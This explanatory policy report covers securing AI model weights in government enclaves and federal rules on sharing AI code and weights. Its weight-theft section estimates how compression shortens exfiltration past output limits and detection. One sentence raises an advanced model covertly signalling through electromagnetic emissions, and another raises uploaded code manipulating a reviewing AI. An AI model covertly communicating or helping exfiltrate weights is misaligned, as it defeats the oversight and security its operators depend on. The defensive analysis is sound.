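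Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The draft therefore requires shielding around the racks that reduces these signals by 100 decibels, leaving one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding also addresses the more speculative danger that an advanced model could deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send a message.

The government accredits its own intelligence rooms, but under the draft a company's chief security officer or site manager would approve the company's facility. The draft asks whether this provides meaningful assurance. The assurance seems weak because the approver works for the company that has already paid for the building, so an outside inspector would be better.

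### Approval by two people

The draft requires two authorized people to approve the most sensitive operations, such as exporting weights. At least one must be a weight custodian from the draft's highest personnel tier. Software can enforce this by splitting the decryption key between them so that neither part is usable on its own.

Suppose that the key is 472. The first custodian gets three random digits, 918, and the second gets 564. To recover the key, a machine adds the digits in each position and keeps only the last digit of each sum:

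9 + 5 = 14 → 4

1 + 6 = 7 → 7

8 + 4 = 12 → 2

Someone who knows only 918 learns nothing about the key, because every three-digit key is still possible. The same is true of real keys, which are much longer.

The benefit can be large. Imagine 20 custodians, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning disloyal in a given year. If any one of them could export the weights alone, the chance of having at least one disloyal custodian would be

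1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^20 ≈ 2%

There are 190 possible pairs of custodians, so the chance that at least two are disloyal is about

190 × (1/1,000)^2 ≈ 0.02%

The rate is invented, and the second figure assumes that the custodians act independently. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

A careless second approver is probably a more common problem than a disloyal one. Microsoft's digital escorts were also supposed to check someone else's work, but many couldn't understand the commands they pasted. A useful approval request would state the file's name, size and destination, and the system would permit only that transfer.

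### How long a theft would take

A limit on outbound data can protect weights even if an attacker has defeated the approval system. The draft requires hardware to cap how much data can leave an enclave each second, so that malicious software can't raise the limit.

The trillion-weight model from the earlier example, at one byte per weight, takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. A thief who can use the whole outbound connection could remove it just as fast. The same 8 × 10^12 bits take much longer on a slower connection:

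8 × 10^12 / 10^7 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, at 10 megabits per second

8 × 10^12 / 10^5 = 80,000,000 seconds, or about 2.5 years, at 100 kilobits per second

The agency can keep a fast inbound connection to deliver new models and slow only the outbound one. After 2.5 years, a thief would probably have an obsolete model.

But a thief can shrink the file first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker could make it 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. They measured the lower figure on a fairly small model and projected the upper one for larger models. Both figures are for weights stored at two bytes each, so the equivalent reduction for one-byte weights is 8 to 50 times.

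| Outbound limit | Full size | 8 times smaller | 50 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 116 days | 19 days |

A shorter transfer also gives the defender less time to notice. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, *p*, of detecting the theft each day. The chance that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds is then

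(1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is 1 percent and the limit is 100 kilobits per second, a thief moving the full file has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finishing undetected. The chance rises to 31 percent if the file is 8 times smaller, and to 83 percent if it is 50 times smaller. An agency that sets its limit by the size of the original file could therefore badly overestimate its protection.

The agency would have to cut the limit to 2 kilobits per second to make the smallest file take 2.5 years as well. Plain English text takes up about 48 bits per word, so the enclave could send out about 40 words per second, enough to serve four people at once if each receives 10 words per second. At 100 kilobits per second, it could serve about 200. RAND's experts disagreed about this tradeoff. Some considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and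 very disruptive.

Agencies can compress the legitimate answers too. Rinberg and colleagues had a model shorten its answers and then encoded them efficiently, which reduced them to about 3 percent of their original size. This would let roughly 30 times as many answers through, though with less detail.

They also tested a method in which a small model asked a large one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, so only ten bits of answers had to cross the boundary. Depending on the test, the small model then solved 7 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and the large model had solved. But on most of the tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from reconsidering its work. The first method is more promising for an agency that needs a tight limit soon.

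Part of a model is usually worth much less than all of it, because each layer depends on the results of the one before. But a thief who has most of the weights might still repair the gaps with further training, so an agency shouldn't assume that an interrupted theft has failed. An adaptation of a published model can be easier to steal. If it takes up 100 million bytes, it can leave in 2.2 hours at 100 kilobits per second, even without compression. The draft acknowledges that output limits work only if the protected model is much larger than the data that has to leave.

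None of these limits apply to an insider who copies the weights onto a portable drive. The trillion-weight model fits on one, and a drive that writes one gigabyte per second can copy it in about 17 minutes. Brown and colleagues exclude such insiders from their estimates. An agency has to rely on locked hardware, searches and the presence of a second person to stop this kind of theft.

If weights leak, a hidden watermark could help investigators prove where the model came from, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. Brown and colleagues consider watermarking the most attractive of the defenses they studied because a watermark is cheap and fairly hard to remove.

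### Encryption and verified chips

Encryption at rest makes a stolen disk of weights useless without the key, which the agency should store somewhere else. But the chips need unencrypted weights to run the model, so someone eventually has to release the key.

The safest way is to release it only to a chip that can prove what it is and what software it has loaded. This proof is called attestation. In a system that meets the draft's requirements, it could work like this:

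1. The AI chip starts up and checks that the manufacturer has signed its basic software, or firmware.
2. It records a fingerprint of everything it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key built into its hardware.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved configurations.
4. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
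5. The chip blocks the rest of the computer from its memory and decrypts the weights.
6. It encrypts any data again before the rest of the computer can read it.

A large model runs on many chips at once, so the links between them also need encryption. An administrator who controls the computer then can't simply copy the weights from memory. When a company's model runs on government hardware, the company could also use attestation to check that its weights are running only on the agreed machines.

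Attestation shows that a chip loaded approved software, but the software may still have flaws. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data. For example, a program allowed to copy numbers between parts of memory and send results to users could send out weights disguised as results. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or bundling operations into larger units and testing each unit as a whole. They don't know whether either approach will work for all training and research.

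Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so the AI chip isn't fully independent of the host computer. Manufacturers also generally don't design their protections to stop physical attacks, so an attacker with laboratory equipment and access to the chip might read weights that an ordinary administrator couldn't.

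In 2024, RAND found overwhelming support among experts for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while it is being processed, but said it was not ready for production. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and a tamper-proof module for storing and using weights eighth. Chip companies have to design such features years before they sell a chip, so an agency that waits until it needs them will have to buy whatever is available.

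### What researchers lose

These restrictions are a minor inconvenience for people who only ask a model questions. They are a much bigger problem for researchers who study its internal calculations or train it further, because that work requires direct access to the weights.

Suppose a researcher normally tries 20 small changes to her program each day. If testing and signing the code take half a day each time, and she needs each result before making the next change, she can try only two a day. A study that needs 100 attempts would take ten working weeks instead of one.

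She can't avoid the delay by taking her data out of the enclave. If a model had 100 layers and each produced 10,000 one-byte numbers per token, each token would generate 8 million bits, which would take 80 seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second. The data for a 1,000-token document would take about 22 hours. The draft proposes processing data inside the enclave and exporting only the results, but that processing also requires signed code.

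This drawback also matters for security, because researchers who look for hidden behavior in a model need this kind of access. An agency could approve flexible research tools in advance, so that researchers can change the settings without submitting new code. But each additional setting would give an attacker more to exploit.

The draft's ban on direct connections may make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Computers that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, which can be as large as the model. The authors suggest that some kinds of training might manage with one exchange a day on physical media, but call the idea speculative. They would reconsider the ban if someone could show that long-distance encrypted links can withstand attacks by a leading state.

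It is also undecided how low the output limit should be and whether an enclave needs its own building, room or rack. Leaving these questions open is expensive for an agency planning a data center now, though the output limit should be easier to change later than the physical layout.

### What federal rules require

The draft borrows its structure from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls for federal information systems. The catalog does bind federal agencies, and other organizations may use it voluntarily. The current release contains 1,014 controls and enhancements, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*.

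Many of these controls have blanks for the agency to fill in. The one on two-person approval, for example, lets the agency decide which actions need it, and the draft lists operations on protected models and their encryption keys. A federal agency could do the same, but NIST doesn't include this control even in its standard set for high-impact systems. An agency can therefore follow the normal rules and still let one administrator export a model.

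NIST is preparing versions of the catalog for AI, called overlays, that will cover model weights. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The latest overlay document NIST has posted is a January 2026 outline about predictive AI, which makes forecasts or sorts data into categories. NIST also plans an overlay for AI developers, which is the most likely to help with weights. NIST says organizations won't have to use the overlays even when they are finished.

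National security systems follow additional rules. The NSA approves encryption for classified information, and its strongest devices, known as Type 1, are available only to the government and its contractors. Under the draft, companies may meet a lower standard, though Type 1 is preferred if the government will cooperate. In 2024, the NSA and partner agencies also published advice on deploying AI securely. It includes isolating stored weights and limiting the ways software can read them, but doesn't require anyone to cap outbound data.

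Congress has come closest to a binding rule on weights. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Defense Department to create a security framework for the AI it acquires. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) shows that the definition of that AI explicitly includes model weights. The framework must address theft, tampering and insider threats. For the most capable systems, contractors must provide protection similar to that of a national security system. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

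The law sets no deadline for implementing the framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). It required only a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026. The department is supposed to apply the framework through its contract rules and CMMC, its program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. But Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) reported that the department paused the next phase of CMMC in mid-July. The pause could delay the AI requirements too.

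Other provisions cover AI security more generally. Section 1512 required a review of the department's AI security, including gaps in current practice, by August 31, 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*). Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing AI models, including their security, by June 2027 (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but Vincent describes its guidance for them as voluntary (*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

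These laws cover only the Defense Department and its contractors. A civilian agency that wants an output limit, two-person approval or verified chips for a company's model has to require them in the contract. It has to adopt them itself for its own models.

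## AI source code: duties to share and restricted repositories

Federal law and White House policy now require agencies to share much of the software they write or commission, and the policy on AI explicitly includes model weights. An agency that keeps a model's weights in a locked enclave may therefore also have to give copies to other agencies. Agencies must still keep classified, export-controlled and personal material from people who aren't allowed to see it. They usually meet both duties through repositories, which are shared stores of code that record every change. A repository can be public, or private and open only to approved users.

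### The White House memorandum

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to share their custom AI code across the federal government, "including models and model weights." The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) signed it on April 3, 2025. The duty covers applications in active use, whether the agency developed or bought them, but not models that are still in testing or have been retired.

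Agencies must also publish their AI code as open source software, which anyone may read, use and change, but only "where practicable." Four exceptions apply to both duties. An agency may withhold code if:

- a law or regulation restricts sharing it, such as patent, export-control or classification rules;
- sharing it would create an identifiable risk to national security, the confidentiality of government information, privacy, or the public's rights or safety;
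- a contract prevents the agency from sharing it; or
- sharing it would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission or operations, or to the security of its systems or staff.

These exceptions are broad, but the word "identifiable" means that the agency should be able to name the risk. Publishing code is riskier than giving it to one other agency, so a good reason not to publish may not justify refusing to share the code within government. The contract exception is the easiest to abuse, because an agency can create it by signing a contract that restricts sharing.

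The memorandum excludes AI components of national security systems. Its definition of an agency also excludes government laboratories that contractors run, such as Los Alamos. Most of the AI that federal employees use every day is commercial, so an agency that uses ChatGPT or Gemini has only what it builds around the product to share.

### What Congress requires

The *SHARE IT Act*, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024, covers every kind of custom software. A 2016 OMB policy had already told agencies to share custom code with one another and, in a pilot program, to publish 20 percent of it (Federal News Network's *Agencies required to share custom software under new law*). Seven years later, thirteen agencies were still not sharing, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology (SHARE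 IT) Act* (2024). The committee blamed weak accountability, including the lack of a requirement to report agencies that refused.

Under the Act, "custom-developed code" is source code that federal employees write as part of their jobs, that contractors produce under an agency contract, or that the federal government otherwise pays for entirely. The term excludes commercial software and code written as a throwaway experiment. An agency must own its custom code, keep it in at least one public or private repository, and give federal employees a way to access it.

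Under the SHARE IT Act, only the metadata for agencies' code has to be public. This is catalog information such as the contract number and a link to the repository, which may lead to a login page. GovCIO Media's *New SHARE IT Act Mandates Federal Code Sharing to Cut Software Costs* wrongly described the Act as requiring agencies to make the code itself public.

Some code is automatically exempt:

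- classified code;
- code written primarily for a national security system;
- code from intelligence agencies; and
- code that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts from disclosure. FOIA lets the public request federal records but protects trade secrets, personal files and some law enforcement methods, among other things.

After consulting the Federal Privacy Council, an agency's chief information officer (CIO) may also exempt code if another law or regulation forbids sharing it or if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to someone's privacy. The CIO must report every exemption each year, including the automatic ones, with a short justification.

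The SHARE IT Act's FOIA exemption applies a test for what the public may see to what other federal agencies may see. If an agency can withhold its fraud-detection code from the public to keep it from criminals, the Act also lets it withhold the code from another agency's fraud investigators. For AI, the memorandum largely closes this gap, because the agency could refuse the investigators only under one of the memorandum's own exceptions.

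The two texts also have different national security exemptions. The Act's exemption depends on what the code was written for, while the memorandum's depends on how the AI is used. If the Army put a civilian agency's translation model into a command system, the memorandum wouldn't cover the Army's use, but the civilian agency would still have to share its original code under the Act.

### Whether weights count as code

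The Act defines source code as commands in a programming language that a computer can run as software. Model weights don't fit this definition because they are numbers rather than commands in a programming language, and a computer can't use them without a separate program that reads them.

Agencies must also share "key technical components" of their code, including "artifacts required to develop, build, test, and deploy the code." Programmers often call a trained model file an artifact, and an agency can't deploy a fraud-detection program without its model. The list also includes "data models," which normally means plans for organizing data, not AI models.

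The agency could reply that the other items on the list, such as documentation and configuration scripts, help people understand or install a program, while weights can be worth more than the program itself. It could add that another agency can train its own model with the same code and so doesn't need these weights. Congress could also easily have mentioned weights, as OMB did less than four months later.

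The Act probably covers weights if the program can't do its job without them, since they are then "required to deploy" it. But neither OMB nor a court seems to have settled the question. It matters mostly for models that aren't yet in active use, because the memorandum already covers those that are.

Agents built on a commercial platform with instructions in English are even harder to fit into the Act. English isn't a programming language, and the Act excludes configuration scripts for commercial software. Most of the agents on GenAI.mil may therefore fall outside the sharing rules, although another office might find them more useful than a repository of code.

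### Who counts as a federal employee

The Act borrows its definition of "federal employee" from section 2105(a) of title 5 of the United States Code. This covers people appointed to the civil service who do federal work under a federal official's supervision. The civil service includes staff of Congress and the courts but not the armed forces. An agency that admits everyone with a .gov or .mil account would therefore get a different group:

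| Person | .gov or .mil account | Federal employee under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian supply clerk at a Marine Corps base | Yes | Yes |
| Senate aide | Yes | Yes |
| Marine | Yes | No |
| Contractor at the Department of Veterans Affairs | Yes | No |
| City clerk | Yes | No |
| Civilian professor at the Naval Postgraduate School | Usually a .edu account | Yes |

The Act sets a minimum for access. An agency may not refuse the professor access because of her email address, but it may also give access to the Marine and the contractor, and often has to if they maintain the code.

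A repository can apply the definition automatically only if it has data on each user's type of employment. The login message that the Federal Housing Finance Agency sends to USAi apparently leaves this out. A repository that received the same message would need another source, such as a personnel database or a sponsor's signature.

### One fraud model, three decisions

Suppose programmers at a civilian benefits agency finish a fraud-detection system in 2026. It consists of 30 source code files, a trained model, and 20,000 real claims for testing. The model scores each new claim from 0 to 1, and investigators examine every claim that scores above 0.8. The system is in active use and entirely unclassified.

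Of the 30 code files, 28 load claims, train the model and display the results. No exemption applies to them, so the agency has to open them to federal employees. It should also publish them, since the memorandum requires this where practicable and an outsider would learn little from them about catching fraud.

The other two files contain the warning signs that the system looks for and the 0.8 cutoff. FOIA probably exempts these files, because it protects law enforcement techniques if revealing them could help people break the law. Under the memorandum, the agency can refuse to publish them because publication would damage the program. But it would struggle to explain why giving them to another agency's fraud team is risky, so it should share them with named investigators.

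The agency should not publish the weights. A criminal who had them could run a false claim through the model thousands of times at home, changing one detail at a time until the score was low. The weights may also contain traces of real claimants' records, a risk that Vought tells agencies to assess. The same FOIA exemption probably applies to the weights, so in this case the agency doesn't have to decide whether they are "artifacts."

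The memorandum still requires the agency to consider sharing the weights within the government. An agency that handles similar claims could receive a copy once tests show that the model doesn't reveal personal details and the recipient can protect the weights properly. An agency with a different kind of program would probably learn more from the code, because it would have to retrain the model on its own claims.

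The agency has to keep the claims in its test data private. They aren't code, though the Act's "artifacts required to... test" could be read to include them. FOIA protects personal files, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing them even between agencies. The memorandum tells agencies to include data used to develop and test AI in their data inventories if open-data law requires it, but an inventory entry describes the data without releasing it. The agency can list the data set and write a few hundred invented claims for other agencies to use in checking that the code works.

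### What agencies have done so far

The Interior Department adopted McInerny and Olsen's *2025 Open-Source Software Policy* on February 2, 2026, when the second of two officials signed it. The policy requires Interior's repositories to be open to at least all federal employees and recommends making them public. Only the CIO's office may exempt code, so developers can't exempt their own. The policy defines a developer as "anyone or anything (including AI agents)" that creates or changes custom code. Staff therefore can't avoid the rules by having an agent write the code, but an agent can't take responsibility for a missing record, so Interior still needs to hold a person accountable.

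GSA's January 2026 policy goes further, requiring teams to write new custom code in publicly readable repositories from the start and to justify any exception (GSA, 2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce requires a CIO's written approval for exemptions, but its policy carries out the 2016 rules, not the Act.

GovCIO Media reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and two of its agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), met the Act's July 21, 2025 deadline for making code and metadata available. However, HHS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* wrongly lists an exemption for code that "falls under" FOIA, which covers nearly all agency records. The Act exempts only code that FOIA protects from disclosure.

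The Act covers code that federal employees create or revise on or after June 21, 2025, so an old program becomes subject to it when an employee changes it. But the same guidance wrongly applies the Act only to code created on or after July 21. Interior's policy includes revised code, but only from the day the policy took effect, more than seven months after the Act did.

In 2025, CDC was using an AI scanner to assign exemptions to its repositories. The agency published the results for staff to check, but contacted a project's team directly only if an exemption looked wrong and had no justification. The sample justification in CDC's instructions is that the code "is used only within CDC infrastructure." This isn't one of the Act's exemptions, and Congress wanted other agencies to be able to find code that only one agency uses. The Act leaves discretionary exemptions to the CIO, so a scanner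 can only suggest them.

Other agencies may have done less, but it is hard to tell. In late August 2026, the government page *Federal Agency Source Code Repositories* listed all 61 of its organizations as "Not yet reported". They included HHS, which had reportedly met the deadline, and the Federal Election Commission, which the Act's definition of an agency excludes. The page is therefore a poor measure of how many agencies share code, but a federal employee looking for another agency's fraud model couldn't have found it there.

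OMB's first public report on the Act was due in December 2025, but none seems to be available. GAO has until December 23, 2026 to assess how agencies have carried out the Act and had not published an assessment by early December. Congress gave agencies no extra money for this work, which may explain some of the delay.

### Who can get into three repositories

All three of these government services run on GitLab, a program for managing repositories, but they admit different people and allow different material:

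| Repository | Who can get in | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| git.mil | Defense Department employees with a Common Access Card, from the internet or the department's network | Unclassified code, including CUI, but no export-controlled code or personal data |
| Defense supercomputing GitLab | Approved supercomputer users with a Common Access Card or a YubiKey, from the defense research network only | Unclassified code and data, including export-controlled code |
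| Login.gov's GitLab | Staff with a GSA email address and a phishing-resistant login | Login.gov's code, most of which is also public on GitHub |

DISA's *GIT-MIL Frequently Asked Questions* says users may not upload export-controlled code to git.mil because access isn't restricted to US persons. Under export law, showing such code to a foreign person can count as an export, even within the United States. A user's smart card proves who the holder is and that the Defense Department issued the card, but the site doesn't use it to check nationality.

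The supercomputing service does accept export-controlled code, and it has more checks. According to HPCMP's *GitLab Service User Guide*, new users log in with a card or a YubiKey (a small hardware security key), but their accounts are blocked until they contact the help desk to activate them. Only an administrator can create groups, which prevents users from opening controlled code to a whole group by mistake.

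A user can still invite any other account holder to a single project, so the protection also depends on who has an account and whether the user chooses the right name from the list. The user can set an expiry date for the invitation, which is a sensible default for a short collaboration. The service doesn't support GitLab's tools for automatically testing and installing code, because they don't work with its login system.

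According to Login.gov's handbook page, *GitLab*, staff work in GitLab, and most repositories are copied to GitHub, where anyone can read them. A few repositories have "private" in their names. Other agencies' employees can't log in to the GitLab site, but they can read the public copies.

Login.gov's engineers log in to GitLab through Login.gov, so an outage could lock them out of the code they need to fix it. Existing access tokens keep working during an outage, which is a good reason to have them, but someone has to revoke them when their owners leave. The team also has emergency procedures for outages.

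People sometimes need to add code to a system without being able to read what is already there. The Army's Project Gatekeeper will let companies upload software to isolated areas without a Common Access Card, according to GovCIO Media's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform*. AI will assess the risks and give the companies immediate feedback. The isolation makes the weaker entry requirement reasonable, because a malicious company could submit harmful code but shouldn't be able to reach the Army's own code. The Army would still need to ensure that uploaded code can't manipulate the AI that examines it.

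### Labels that travel with code

A repository's login rules no longer apply once somebody downloads a file. For this reason, the Defense Department puts distribution statements on technical documents and software. Each statement tells anyone who has a copy who else may receive it:

| Statement | Who may receive the material |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
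| D | The Defense Department and its US contractors |
| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only people approved by the office that controls the material |

Statements B through E also include a date, the office to ask about wider release, and a reason for the restriction, such as export control or a company's trade secrets. They apply to both classified and unclassified material, so an unclassified program can still be closed to most of the government.

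A distribution statement doesn't replace a repository's own rules. Every git.mil user is in the audience for Statement E, but export-controlled code with that statement still can't go there. A distribution statement also isn't an exemption under the SHARE IT Act. If an Interior employee asks for code with Statement D, the Defense Department needs another legal basis to refuse, such as export-control law.

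The label works only if people or tools enforce it, and it is easy to lose. If it appears only in a "readme" file at the top of a project, a programmer who copies one function into another project leaves the label behind. An AI coding assistant can also lose the label when it reads restricted code and writes a close imitation into a new file. Putting the label in every file helps, and a repository can automatically keep any file without Statement A out of a public copy. For code that an assistant writes, the safest rule is to apply the strictest label on anything the assistant read, as with classified answers.

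### Plans and keys in public repositories

In June 2025, reporters learned about an unannounced federal AI platform by reading GSA's public code. 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump’s Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* described an early version of AI.gov, a site planned to launch on July 4. It was to include a chatbot, a way for agencies' programs to use models from several companies, and a tool to show how much each team used AI.

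The code was public, and 404 Media reported no passwords or personal data in it. GSA had favored open development for about a decade, so the programmers may have been following normal practice. The agency lost control of its announcement, but the public learned about a plan to monitor employees' use of AI before it took effect. Agencies can keep a launch date secret by leaving it out of their public code.

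On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), posted a script on GitHub that contained a private API key for xAI, the maker of Grok. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant cited by Krebs on Security (2025), said the key gave access to at least 52 of the company's models. The key let people use the models but not copy their weights.

The repository disappeared soon after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the story appeared. Deleting a file doesn't disable the key in it, so anyone who has copied the key can use it until the company revokes it. Earlier that year, another DOGE employee had left an xAI key exposed for two months, and the models it gave access to included some made for Elon Musk's companies. There was no evidence that either key opened government records, but Elez's carelessness was a reasonable cause for concern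 because he had access to sensitive databases at several agencies.

A contractor for CISA caused a larger leak. *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) describes a public repository named "Private CISA" that exposed 844 megabytes of agency data for almost six months. The data included administrator credentials for three servers in Amazon's government cloud and passwords for dozens of internal systems. After Krebs alerted CISA in May 2026, the agency took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many of the other secrets. CISA blamed the delay on the complexity of its systems.

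These mistakes were not rare. Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reported that about 200,000 of the working credentials in public repositories had appeared after GitHub began blocking recognizable ones by default. The block evidently misses many credentials.

Agencies can reduce this risk by keeping keys in a separate, protected store, so the code contains only references to them. They can also scan files before publication. The checklist in CMS's *Exemptions* has staff confirm that a project contains no credentials or personal data and doesn't connect to the agency's internal systems. But a checklist only helps if people know what is in the code, and none of these measures would stop a contractor who sets up a personal repository without telling anyone. To deal with that case, an agency has to search public sites for its own secrets and practice canceling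 them quickly.

### Open code and secret methods

Sharing code saves money, though how much is uncertain. Remy DeCausemaker, who leads open source work at CMS, told GovCIO Media that reusing 1 percent of existing code would save $5 million and reusing 10 percent would save about $25 million. At the first rate, 10 percent would save $50 million, so these figures are rough guesses. Agencies can get most of this benefit by sharing code with each other, without publishing it.

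Open code lets the public check how the government makes decisions. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs noted that if a contractor keeps sole control of a computer model used to analyze regulations, the model's code doesn't count as a government record and FOIA doesn't apply. The SHARE IT Act addresses this by requiring agencies to obtain enough rights in new contracts to share custom code.

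The security case is harder to settle. GSA argues that openness, combined with secure programming practices, makes technology safer. This resembles a principle the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A single theft makes code dangerous if its safety depends on nobody reading it.

But publication also helps attackers, so its value depends on who reads the code. Suppose that every reviewer, friendly or hostile, is equally likely to be the first to find a certain flaw. If four employees review a private repository and one spy has a stolen copy, the chance that a friendly reviewer finds it first is

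4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

If the agency publishes the code and attracts five attackers and *h* helpful outsiders, the chance becomes

(4 + *h*) / (4 + *h* + 5)

This reaches 80 percent only when *h* is 16. The numbers are invented, but many government programs are obscure and might not attract even one helpful reviewer. The formula also leaves out a benefit of publication, that more reviewers usually find the flaw sooner.

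British experience supports arguments both for and against publishing government code. In November 2026, *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the security company ControlPlane had found serious flaws and leaked credentials in the British government's public code. The company could find them because the code was open, but so could anyone else. AI makes such searches easier for both defenders and attackers. An agency should therefore scan its code with the best models it can get and fix what they find before publishing it. It shouldn't publish unless it has someone to fix the flaws that outsiders report later.

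Fraud detection is the best argument against complete openness. An agency can publish a login system's code and still keep the key secret, but a fraud detector's warning signs need the same secrecy as a key. If applicants learn that claims above $9,000 get extra scrutiny, some dishonest ones will claim $8,900 to avoid it.

Secrecy can also hide bad methods. Until 2021, Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, used a model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* later obtained the code, trained model and training data, and reported in 2023 that the model gave people higher risk scores for being female or for not speaking Dutch well. Publishing those two factors would have helped cheats very little, because they couldn't easily change either one, but it would have let the people under suspicion challenge the model years earlier.

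For each warning sign its model uses, an agency can ask whether a dishonest applicant could easily change it. The agency has good reason to keep a sign secret if she could, as with the amount of a claim, but it should disclose signs she couldn't change, such as her age or sex, because keeping those secret mostly protects the agency from criticism. Independent auditors should see the whole system, including the secret parts and the weights, under a confidentiality agreement. The agency can then publish their findings on how often the model is wrong, and about whom, without revealing how to get a false claim past the model.
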